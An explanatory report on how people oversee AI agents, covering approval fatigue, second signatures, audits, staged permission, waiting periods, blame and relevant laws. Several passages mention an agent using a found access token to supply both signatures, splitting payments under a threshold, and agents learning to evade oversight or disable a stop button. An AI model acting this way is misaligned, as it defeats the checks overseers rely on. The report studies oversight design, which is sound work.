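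Anthropic doesn't recommend replacing the person everywhere. It says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its testers caught few dangerous commands, but those commands were planted in the middle of routine coding. An engineer who reviews one deletion that she has been expecting is in a very different position. If she would catch more than 89% of bad deletions, she is a better check than the program was in that experiment.

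Some customers already divide the work this way. Kunsman checks each action himself when he works on live infrastructure, because "you're still responsible for what happens". Evan Magnussen of the healthcare company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

A user can also write a rule that makes Claude Code ask about particular commands while auto mode handles the rest. According to Anthropic's description of the order of checks, these rules take effect before a command reaches the automated reviewer, so the person becomes the only check. If an engineer writes such a rule for database deletions and then approves one out of habit, the automated reviewer won't block it.

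## What do second signatures, audits and staged permission add?

When an engineer is the only check on her agent's deletion, whether a mistake is caught depends on how carefully she reads one request. Her company can add a second reviewer, such as a colleague in finance who has no stake in finishing the migration by Monday and can hold up a doubtful payment without delaying her own work. The company can also set aside paid hours for reviewing, keep records that show when the same mistake occurs across a hundred agents, and change every agent's permissions in response. A single approver can do little of this, and she may not know that a colleague's agent made the same mistake last week.

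### Two people for one action

Under a two-person rule, an action takes effect only if two authorised people agree to it. To launch some nuclear missiles, for example, two officers must turn keys at the same moment, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Companies use a milder version, called separation of duties, in which the person who enters a payment cannot also release it. EU law also requires two people to verify some biometric identifications.

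These rules protect better against dishonesty than against mistakes. A thief in the accounts department has to recruit or deceive a colleague, and the theft fails if the colleague declines to help. The second person can stop an honest mistake only by noticing it.

AI agents make it harder to tell how many people have agreed. Suppose the weekend agent enters the supplier's payment through the engineer's account, and she releases it from the same account. The bank's records show one person doing both. The two duties are separate only if the agent has its own account, which can enter payments but not release them, and somebody in finance checks the amount against the supplier's contract before releasing the payment. Even then, an agent that found the finance department's access token, as the agent in the PocketOS accident found Crane's, could supply both signatures. A second agent is a poor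 substitute for the second person, because two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake.

Spending thresholds can also miss split payments. If payments over $5,000 need a second signature, an agent that pays a $9,000 bill in two equal instalments avoids that requirement, even if it split the bill for an innocent reason. As with spending caps, the rule has to cover the total as well as each payment.

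### What happens when two nurses check a dose

Hospitals offer the best evidence on whether second signatures catch mistakes, because children's hospitals have used them for decades. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues, 2021), observers on nine wards of a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients and recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

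Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses. The second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases (1%). In 3,296 cases (92.5%) the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose she had worked out. In the other 231 cases the check was incomplete or missing.

The required checks made no clear difference to errors. The odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a double check as without one, but the plausible range was 0.65 to 1.21, so the checks could have prevented many errors or none. Patient Safety Solutions' *More Caution on Double Checks* (2020), a commentary on the study, reports 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 other doses. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

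This is strong evidence that a rule can produce thousands of second signatures but very few independent checks. The 36 independent checks are too few to show whether such checks fail.

Checks that nurses chose to make looked more useful. The policy let nurses decide whether 1,577 doses needed a second check, and they asked for one on 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they chose to have checked, although few of these checks were independent either. The nurses may have recognised which doses needed another look. But careful nurses may ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes anyway, and an observational study can't easily separate the two explanations.

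Evidence from one experiment is more favourable to second checks. Douglass and colleagues (2018), whose results Patient Safety Solutions summarises, randomly assigned emergency nurses to single or double checks on a simulated patient, with planted errors. The share of nurses who noticed that a dose was wrong for the patient's weight was 9% with a single check and 33% with a double check. The share who noticed that they had the wrong vial was 54% with a single check and 100% with a double check.

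If two nurses each had a 9% chance of noticing the wrong dose and never spoke to each other, at least one would notice it 1 − 0.91² ≈ 17% of the time. The pairs noticed it about twice as often, perhaps because they talked. A nurse who was confused by the order always raised it with her partner, while nurses without a partner often dismissed their doubts. In some pairs, though, the second nurse, who tended to be older and more experienced, persuaded the first to ignore a real error.

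The wider evidence on double-checking is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses had a chance to catch 29 errors at the double check and caught none, though in 14 cases they had discussed the step that was wrong. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, participants typically carried out only one of the seven parts of the double check.

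Second checks also take a lot of time for each error they prevent. An older study, which *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without. At 6.4 minutes a check, preventing one error would take about 124 hours. That could be worthwhile for a drug that can kill a child, but hardly for a vitamin. The calculation is rough because the older study found far fewer errors than Westbrook and colleagues did, so it must have counted them differently.

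A second signature can make each signer less careful, an effect researchers call diffusion of responsibility. Suppose an engineer who decides alone would catch half of all bad deletions. If a colleague must also sign, and each relies on the other enough to catch only 30%, together they miss 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. The company has doubled the work to catch one more bad deletion in every hundred.

According to Patient Safety Solutions, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices recommends that two people reach their conclusions separately before comparing them. In the weekend migration, a colleague would compare the two databases herself before seeing the engineer's results. If the engineer instead writes, "I've checked the copy, can you sign off the deletion?", she primes her colleague to agree.

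The institute would also reserve double checks for selected cases, such as where an error would do the most harm. This makes sense because people have limited attention, and *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* found that nurses often skip or weaken the checks when they are interrupted or have heavy workloads. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units for newborns, seems to contradict the advice. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that checked every drug. But units with no second check were not clearly worse than units that checked everything, so the checks probably don't explain the difference. Units with many errors may have introduced selective checks in response.

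### Amazon's extra approvals

In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that senior engineers at the company would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). In a statement, Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. It said that only one of the incidents involved such tools, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

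The documents behind the story are harder to dismiss. Roytburg (2026) writes in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about those incidents. That same week, Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for the site's technology, told staff that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes to the most critical parts of the site.

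That friction was a 90-day programme covering about 335 critical systems, including ordering and payments, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. Engineers had to document their changes, follow automated reliability checks and get additional approvals. NDTV reports that two reviews were required. The programme seems to have applied to critical changes in general, which would fit Amazon's denial that it had a rule specifically about AI. An outage on March 5 reportedly lost 6.3 million orders, so a company could justify a lot of review to prevent another.

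Amazon has publicly confirmed adding a second check elsewhere. After one of its cloud services was interrupted in December 2025, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, not AI, and said its new safeguards included "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems.

None of these accounts gives outage figures for the months after the changes, so they can't show whether the extra reviews worked. In the wiki incident, a senior engineer could have stopped the change if they knew the page was out of date, but would have approved it if they only checked that it matched the page. Amazon also said that its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have. Limiting how far a single change can spread would help even when both reviewers miss the error.

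In June, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reported that Amazon's top security engineer considered human approval a broken model because people are inconsistent. Amazon's way of measuring work may have made this worse, because a reviewer whose manager counts completed reviews has a reason to finish them quickly. In a memo to engineers, published in October as *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), engineering leaders admit that the company has sometimes measured work by the number of code changes and reviews, and they call such measures deeply flawed.

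### Reviewing a sample of past actions

An organisation that can't review everything can audit a random sample. If reviewers examine a share *s* of all actions, and *k* of the actions are bad, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad action is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

| Bad actions | Chance that a 5% sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 45 | 90% |

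The reviewer also has to recognise the bad action. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad actions they examine, the chance of catching at least one of 20 falls from 64% to 40%, and the agent would have to take 91 bad actions, instead of 45, before the chance of catching at least one reached 90%.

Sampling is good at finding repeated mistakes, and agents are prone to these because every copy with the same instructions may make the same mistake. Suppose an agent adds a wrong fee to one invoice a day, and auditors check a random 5% of invoices. On average, the first wrong invoice they check will be the twentieth. By then 19 other customers have paid too much, but the company can refund them all and correct the agent's instructions.

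A single irreversible act is different because an audit can't undo it. If the weekend agent deletes the only copy of the customer records, there is only a 5% chance that the auditor will examine the deletion, and by then the records will be gone.

Auditors can improve on this by examining a larger share of the dangerous actions. A 5% sample of 1,000 actions means 50 reviews. If eight of the 1,000 are irreversible, in line with Anthropic's estimate of 0.8%, the auditor can use those 50 reviews to examine all eight and 42 of the others. If the company also holds the eight until someone has examined them, the review can prevent harm.

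People can easily read too much into a clean audit. If reviewers find nothing wrong in *n* randomly chosen actions, the share of bad actions could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. Sixty clean actions are therefore compatible with a rate of 5%. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 actions and find nothing wrong, which would take 75 hours at 90 seconds each.

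Audits also deter employees from being careless, because they know they may have to explain a payment later. An agent has no job or savings to lose, so an audit changes its behaviour only if people act on the findings.

### What regular reviewing is like

Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations. The tutors found the reviewing repetitive, calling it "boring" and "like a chore", and brought it up less and less in their weekly meetings as the term went on. They were unsure what to look for, and one realised that they had seen a problem in one conversation and the opposite in another.

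In week 9 the researchers changed the review software. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them, share them with one another, send messages to students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier feedback to rewrite the assistant's instructions, mainly so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer. Afterwards, seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for mastery, which covers how well they understood their task and its effects, and the eighth gave the same rating. But they still doubted that their reviews did much to improve the assistant.

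Seven tutors valued the filter because it let them choose which conversations to read, including more interesting ones. Such choice would be a problem in an audit, because the calculations above hold only for a random sample and reviewers would miss faults in dull conversations. A company could let reviewers choose some of their cases and assign the rest at random.

The study was about how the tutors experienced the work, so it can't show how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. But it suggests that a company should tell its auditors what counts as a fault and show them what changed because of their work. A better interface only partly made up for the lack of this guidance and feedback.

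### Permission in stages

An organisation can also reduce its checks as an AI system builds up a good record. On October 5, 2026, a state-approved pilot began in Utah that lets Nolla Health's AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes how the physician's role changes as the number of patients grows. The last column of the table applies the 3/*n* rule.

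| Patients | What a physician does | Highest plausible error rate if no errors have appeared by the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | 0.6% |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

Even if 100 prescriptions contain no errors, the error rate could still be 3%. At that rate, the AI would make about 12 errors among the next 400 patients before any physician looked at their prescriptions. That seems tolerable here, because the AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, and a patient who reacts badly to a cream can usually stop using it. Rare dangers may not appear at any stage. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing among the first 500.

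The value of the record also depends on how the physicians review the AI's choices. If they see each choice before forming their own view, 100 approvals in a row may show only that physicians tend to agree with what they are shown.

Staged permission suits agents that often repeat the same action, such as approving small refunds. It does little for the weekend migration, because the agent may delete a customer database only once and so can't first complete 100 supervised deletions. A good record with emails is also weak evidence that the agent will handle databases safely. Practising on realistic copies of the database would help.

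A company should also be ready to take permission back. It could return the agent to the first stage after one serious error. It could do the same after switching to a new version of the underlying model, because the agent's track record comes from the old version.

### Waiting periods for whole classes of decisions

Institutions can impose a delay on a whole type of decision. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called this a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also outlines legislation that could require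 a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

Holding a payment lets someone check whether that transfer is wrong, while waiting to use a new model gives people time to find its faults before it influences many later decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued more generally that companies should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

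Whether 14 days is long enough depends on how quickly testers find problems. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that testers would take 30 days on average to find, with the same chance of finding it each day. They would have a 37% chance of finding it within 14 days, 86% within 60 days and 95% within 90 days.

Amodei also proposes evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to employees'. Independent evaluators would have less reason than the company's staff to want the wait to end quickly. They would still need the power to extend it, or a flaw they found on day 13 might change nothing.

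A company that imposes a wait on itself can shorten it when a competitor pulls ahead. Lotz reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A legal waiting period would apply to competitors too, so each company would lose less by waiting.

### Who takes the blame

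Each of these arrangements also affects who takes the blame when something goes wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex automated system fails, people may blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

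One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and many people blamed the operators for not noticing. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. An engineer who sees `DROP DATABASE customers_old`, with no sign of whether another complete copy exists, is in a similar position.

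Elish's argument is based on a few well-known accidents, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It also doesn't rule out individual fault. Someone who turns off every safeguard to save time has made a real choice, and people who never have to answer for their approvals have less reason to read the requests.

Amazon's statements partly fit Elish's pattern. The company blamed user error for both the cloud interruption and the shopping site incident. But it also added safeguards after the cloud interruption and acknowledged that its systems had let the shopping site error spread too far. Blaming only the engineers would have left those weaknesses in place.

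A second signature doesn't solve the problem of blame, because after an accident the company can still blame both signers.

Amodei would divide legal responsibility according to fault. He writes that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not by itself protect them (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz, a commentator who often criticizes Anthropic, agrees. Both think regulation is needed as well as liability.

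In the weekend migration, the engineer bears much of the fault if she approved the deletion despite having a clear warning, enough time to read it and the freedom to refuse. Her manager bears more of it if the engineer had 50 agents to supervise, and the software's developer bears more if the request did not make clear that no other complete copy existed.

The company can tell these cases apart only if its logs are detailed enough. A log with just her name and the time, 2:14 a.m., makes the deletion look like her decision. If the log also includes the exact request she saw, how long she had it open and how many others she had answered that night, it may show that she had little chance of catching the mistake.

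## What do laws and official guidance require?

Few laws require a person to approve an automated system's actions one at a time. Most require that people can monitor a system, stop it or correct its decisions, which allows for later and automated checks. The table shows where a person has to decide before the system acts.

| Rule | Must a person decide before the act? | Status in December 2026 |
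|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14, general rule | No, but people must be able to override and stop the system | Law, applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, Article 14, remote biometric identification | Yes, two people, with exceptions | Law, applies from December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Sometimes; in other cases a person must review the decision afterwards on request | Law, has applied since 2018 |
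| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Yes, for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions | Voluntary guidance |
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Not for each attack | Binding within the US military |
| Statements on nuclear weapons | Yes, for the decision to use them | Political commitments |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Moving customer records to a new database is not a listed use, so the act would not require oversight of the weekend migration, but it would if the company used the same agent to sort job applications.

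*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires companies that supply high-risk systems (providers) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

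None of these provisions requires a person to approve an AI agent's actions in real time. Baum and Laux interpret the oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires as the ability to stop a system rather than approval before it acts.

Article 14 is less clear about how late the correction may come. People can override an irreversible action only before it takes effect, so effective oversight of such actions seems to need a hold, an approval or a limit set in advance, although the article names none of them. Baum and colleagues think that advance limits are "arguably in line" with the article. A company could argue that weekly log reviews happen "while the system is in use", since it runs for months, but those reviews could come too late to stop an irreversible action. An automated reviewer could support the overseers but not replace them, because the article requires that people can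 oversee the system.

Article 14 also sets no minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch. A provider could supply clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and the overseers might still miss most of the dangerous actions.

No court has settled these questions, because Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as CV sorting, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for those that belong to regulated products, such as medical devices. Most systems already in use on the new dates will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by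 August 2030 even without such a change.

### Two people for one match

Article 14 does require human approval before anyone acts on a match from remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd by comparing video with a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm the match.

How much this adds depends on what "separately" means. In the study of children's wards, the second nurse checked independently in only 1% of cases where hospital policy required a second check. According to the act's preamble, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and automatic logging of each verification by the system can be enough. Such a log would show two names and two times, but not whether the second person had already seen the first person's answer.

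The rule also has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. EU or national lawmakers can drop the requirement for a second person in these areas if they consider it disproportionate. One argument for the exception is that a suspect may leave a railway station before two officers have compared the pictures. But these authorities can detain and deport people, so the exception may remove the second check where a wrong match does the most harm. The rest of Article 14 still applies to these systems.

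### How the act treats agents

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission explains that the ordinary rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, though it calls its views preliminary. An agent's autonomy and use of tools can count towards classifying the underlying model as a "systemic risk", which gives the model's provider extra duties. The July amendments mention "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but the list sets no rule about human approval.

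Whether an agent is high-risk can depend on how its provider describes it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify an agent advertised for almost any task as high-risk unless the provider consistently excluded high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise. A company that buys a general agent and adapts it to sort CVs can become subject to the provider's duties.

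Adding a human approver doesn't avoid these duties. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the draft treats human involvement as a requirement for high-risk systems, not a reason to take them off the list, because it doesn't change a system's purpose. The draft is not binding and covers only classification. The Commission planned separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements, including Article 14.

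Those guidelines will have to address problems that software that sorts CVs doesn't have. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) identifies one of them, the risk that training by trial and error leads an agent to evade oversight. A stop button would offer little protection against such an agent if the agent could disable it.

The act's focus on purpose also makes it a poor fit for irreversible actions. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter can easily correct the ranking, while an agent that can delete a company's only customer database may not be. The Commission must consider how easily people can reverse an outcome when it adds uses to the high-risk list, but the list doesn't depend on what a particular agent has permission to do. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a statement of November 16, 2026 by the Commission's scientific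 and ethics advisers, recommends stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, as well as for high-risk ones.

### A right to have a person look again

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

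Article 22 therefore contains two rules about timing. If no exception applies, a person must take part before the decision takes effect. Baum and Laux note that many lawyers read this as requiring a human in the loop. If the contract or consent exception applies, a program can decide at once, and a person has to look at the case only if someone asks.

The company normally has a month to respond to such a request, and can take another two months if the case is complex. That delay may be tolerable for a refused credit card, because the bank can issue the card later. But a review does little for a family whose mortgage application a program rejected if another buyer has taken the house by then.

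Article 22 of the GDPR still applies when a person merely clicks "approve" on an automated decision. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a decision falls outside the article only if someone with the authority and competence to change it is meaningfully involved. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. Article 22 can therefore still cover a score that a lender's employee almost always follows.

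Article 22 probably wouldn't cover the weekend agent's deletion, payment and email, since none of them is a decision about a particular customer, but it probably would cover cancelling the contracts of customers whose records failed to match. Other parts of the GDPR do apply to the deletion. The company must protect personal data against accidental loss and be able to restore it promptly after an incident. It must also tell the regulator about any loss that puts people at risk, normally within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. These duties concern the result, so the company can meet them with approvals, holds, backups or a combination.

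### Singapore's advice on agents

Singapore has non-binding guidance written specifically for AI agents. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), gives the launch date as January 22, 2026. IMDA revised the framework in May after comments from more than 60 companies.

IMDA recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent, and for any others the user chooses, such as purchases above a certain amount. It also suggests letting reviewers edit a plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it, or requiring them to write a justification before deciding on a high-risk action.

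If no supervisor is reachable, IMDA recommends denying the action by default. Its framework gives no guidance for cases where denial may cause harm, such as a payment due on Sunday.

IMDA also recommends auditing approvers, because they can tire. A company would track how often they reject or change an action, how long they take, and whether anyone's decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. These figures are easy to collect but are weaker evidence of attention than planted test requests, since a reviewer who knows the system well may decide quickly and still be paying attention.

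One of the framework's case studies relies mainly on a decision made in advance. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises the records the agent may use, the expense limits and a maximum total transfer, and secure hardware checks every action against this authorisation. The director has to approve only one authorisation a month, at a time when she can read it properly. The cap on the total would not by itself catch a payroll that overpaid one employee and underpaid another.

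The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain, and would let an agent act with fewer approvals as it proves reliable. Batch review, one of the alternatives it lists, can prevent a mistake only if the software waits to carry out any of the actions until someone has reviewed the whole batch.

Bengio and colleagues also want people to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent through controls it can't tamper with. They report a similar requirement in a Chinese safety framework, which calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for highly autonomous systems. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies, contributed to the consensus document. It is good evidence of what experts agree on, but not that the measures work, and it has no legal force.

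### US guidance

US guidance leaves more decisions to each organisation. The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organisations to define, assess and document how people will oversee their AI systems. It doesn't prescribe human approval before an AI system acts.

Federal agencies have firmer rules for their own "high-impact" uses of AI. A memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21 (April 2025), requires human oversight suited to the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. People affected by a decision should also have access to timely human review and appeal, where appropriate, so an agency can combine live checks with later ones.

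NIST has also asked companies about the security of agents. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity replied that approval fatigue is a core weakness, and Microsoft argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. These companies sell agents and benefit when customers need fewer approvals, but the experiments on approvers support their point about fatigue. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance for organisations that want to use agents.

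### Weapons

Weapons are the hardest case for live approval, because nobody can undo a death and a person may have only seconds to decide. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes.

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials have explained that a commander can do this by deciding when, where and against what kinds of target to use a weapon that then selects individual targets itself, so a person doesn't have to control the weapon by hand.

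Much of the control therefore comes before the attack. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions from an operator. The directive exempts some defensive systems from the senior review if a person supervises them and they protect ships or bases against very fast or very numerous attacks by objects such as missiles.

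Suppose ten missiles flying at 300 metres a second appear on a ship's radar 24 kilometres away. They will arrive in 80 seconds. An officer who needs 20 seconds to judge each target can approve only four interceptions in that time. Blocking every action that nobody has approved protects a database, but here it could let the other six missiles through and sink the ship.

Even when a person decides, a short deadline can leave her dependent on the machine. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing both people aboard. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had little independent information with which to question the classification in that time.

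Critics of the US directive object that almost any arrangement could count as "appropriate". The Defense Department values that flexibility, since the right amount of human involvement differs between a missile defence system and a drone searching for people. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed stricter rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. Other autonomous weapons would be restricted to certain kinds of target, places and periods, and a person would have to be able to intervene and switch them off. Even these rules wouldn't require a person to approve every shot.

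No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons yet. Governments have discussed them for years in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of weapon, and a group of government experts has worked on elements of a possible agreement. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. Governments also disagree about how much human involvement any rules should require, and when.

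Governments have gone further on nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, the United Kingdom and France committed to keeping humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements, and other countries can't easily verify compliance with them.

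The 2022 commitment is broader because it also covers the information behind the decision. A leader who has ten minutes to respond to an AI system's report of an attack formally decides alone, but the decision may depend almost entirely on whether the report is right. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. He was right, in part because he had knowledge the warning system lacked. One success doesn't show how often people in his position would be right, but it does show that a human check adds something only if the person has such knowledge.

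### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such policies can do more harm than good. Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some stressed that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required "meaningful" human input. All assumed that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence Green reviewed suggested that they mostly can't.

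The second step of the argument is that governments relying on that assumption can adopt faulty or controversial systems by pointing out that a person has the final word. The person then fails to catch a system's mistakes and takes the blame for them, while the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility. The policy therefore makes it easier for agencies to use harmful systems, even though it was meant to protect people.

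In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, although the company that developed it kept its method secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and relied on judges to use their discretion. It did not require evidence that judges who had read the warnings would give the score the right weight.

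Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

In the weekend migration, the first stage would require the company to test its approvers before letting an agent delete databases. Suppose it wanted to show that they catch at least 90% of bad deletions. If their true rate were only 90%, they would catch *n* planted requests in a row with probability 0.9^*n*, which falls below 5% at *n* = 29, so the company would need 29 catches without a miss. Approvers who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, would almost certainly miss one of the first few planted requests.

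Green wrote before today's agents existed, about government algorithms, most of which advise officials. The argument about evidence applies easily to agents, but the demand for democratic approval makes much more sense for a welfare agency than for a private company's database.

### Replies to Green

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price identify several purposes of human involvement besides catching mistakes, such as giving reasons for a decision, treating the affected person with dignity, accepting responsibility and slowing a process down. A person can serve some of these purposes well even if she is poor at spotting errors.

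A named human can also keep a decision open to challenge. Someone who loses a welfare payment can ask the responsible official for reasons, point out that the agency has confused her with somebody else, and appeal if the official won't listen. Kaminski and Urban (2021) defend such a right in *The Right to Contest AI*. Unlike a tired approver, the affected person brings new information and has a strong reason to read the decision carefully.

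This is a good argument for human review but a weak one for live approval, because an official can hear an objection after a program has decided, provided she has the power to change the result. Requiring prior approval can even undermine that review. If a company could call a decision "human" because someone had clicked a button, the affected person might lose the right to human intervention under Article 22. Contestability also depends on people finding out about a decision while someone can still reverse it, which is possible when a welfare payment has been stopped but not when a medical record has been deleted or a person has died.

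Green's standard may also be too demanding. Agencies rarely prove that their officials decide well without algorithms, and gathering evidence could delay a useful system for years. A fair test would compare the system and its overseers with how the agency decides now. That comparison would still require evidence, so it changes Green's first stage less than it might seem.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of AI*, Johann Laux (2023) accepts that overseers are unreliable but would keep them and design institutions that limit the trust placed in them. Laux proposes, among other principles, that overseers justify their decisions, serve limited terms and decide collectively. Laux also criticises the AI Act for leaving developers' oversight duties poorly defined.

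The Commission's planned guidelines could fill part of that gap. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and the Commission could use the guidelines to ask providers to demonstrate this by testing whether overseers catch planted mistakes. That would bring the law close to the first stage of Green's proposal. If the Commission asks only for instructions, warnings and a stop button, a provider could comply without finding out whether anyone catches the system's mistakes.
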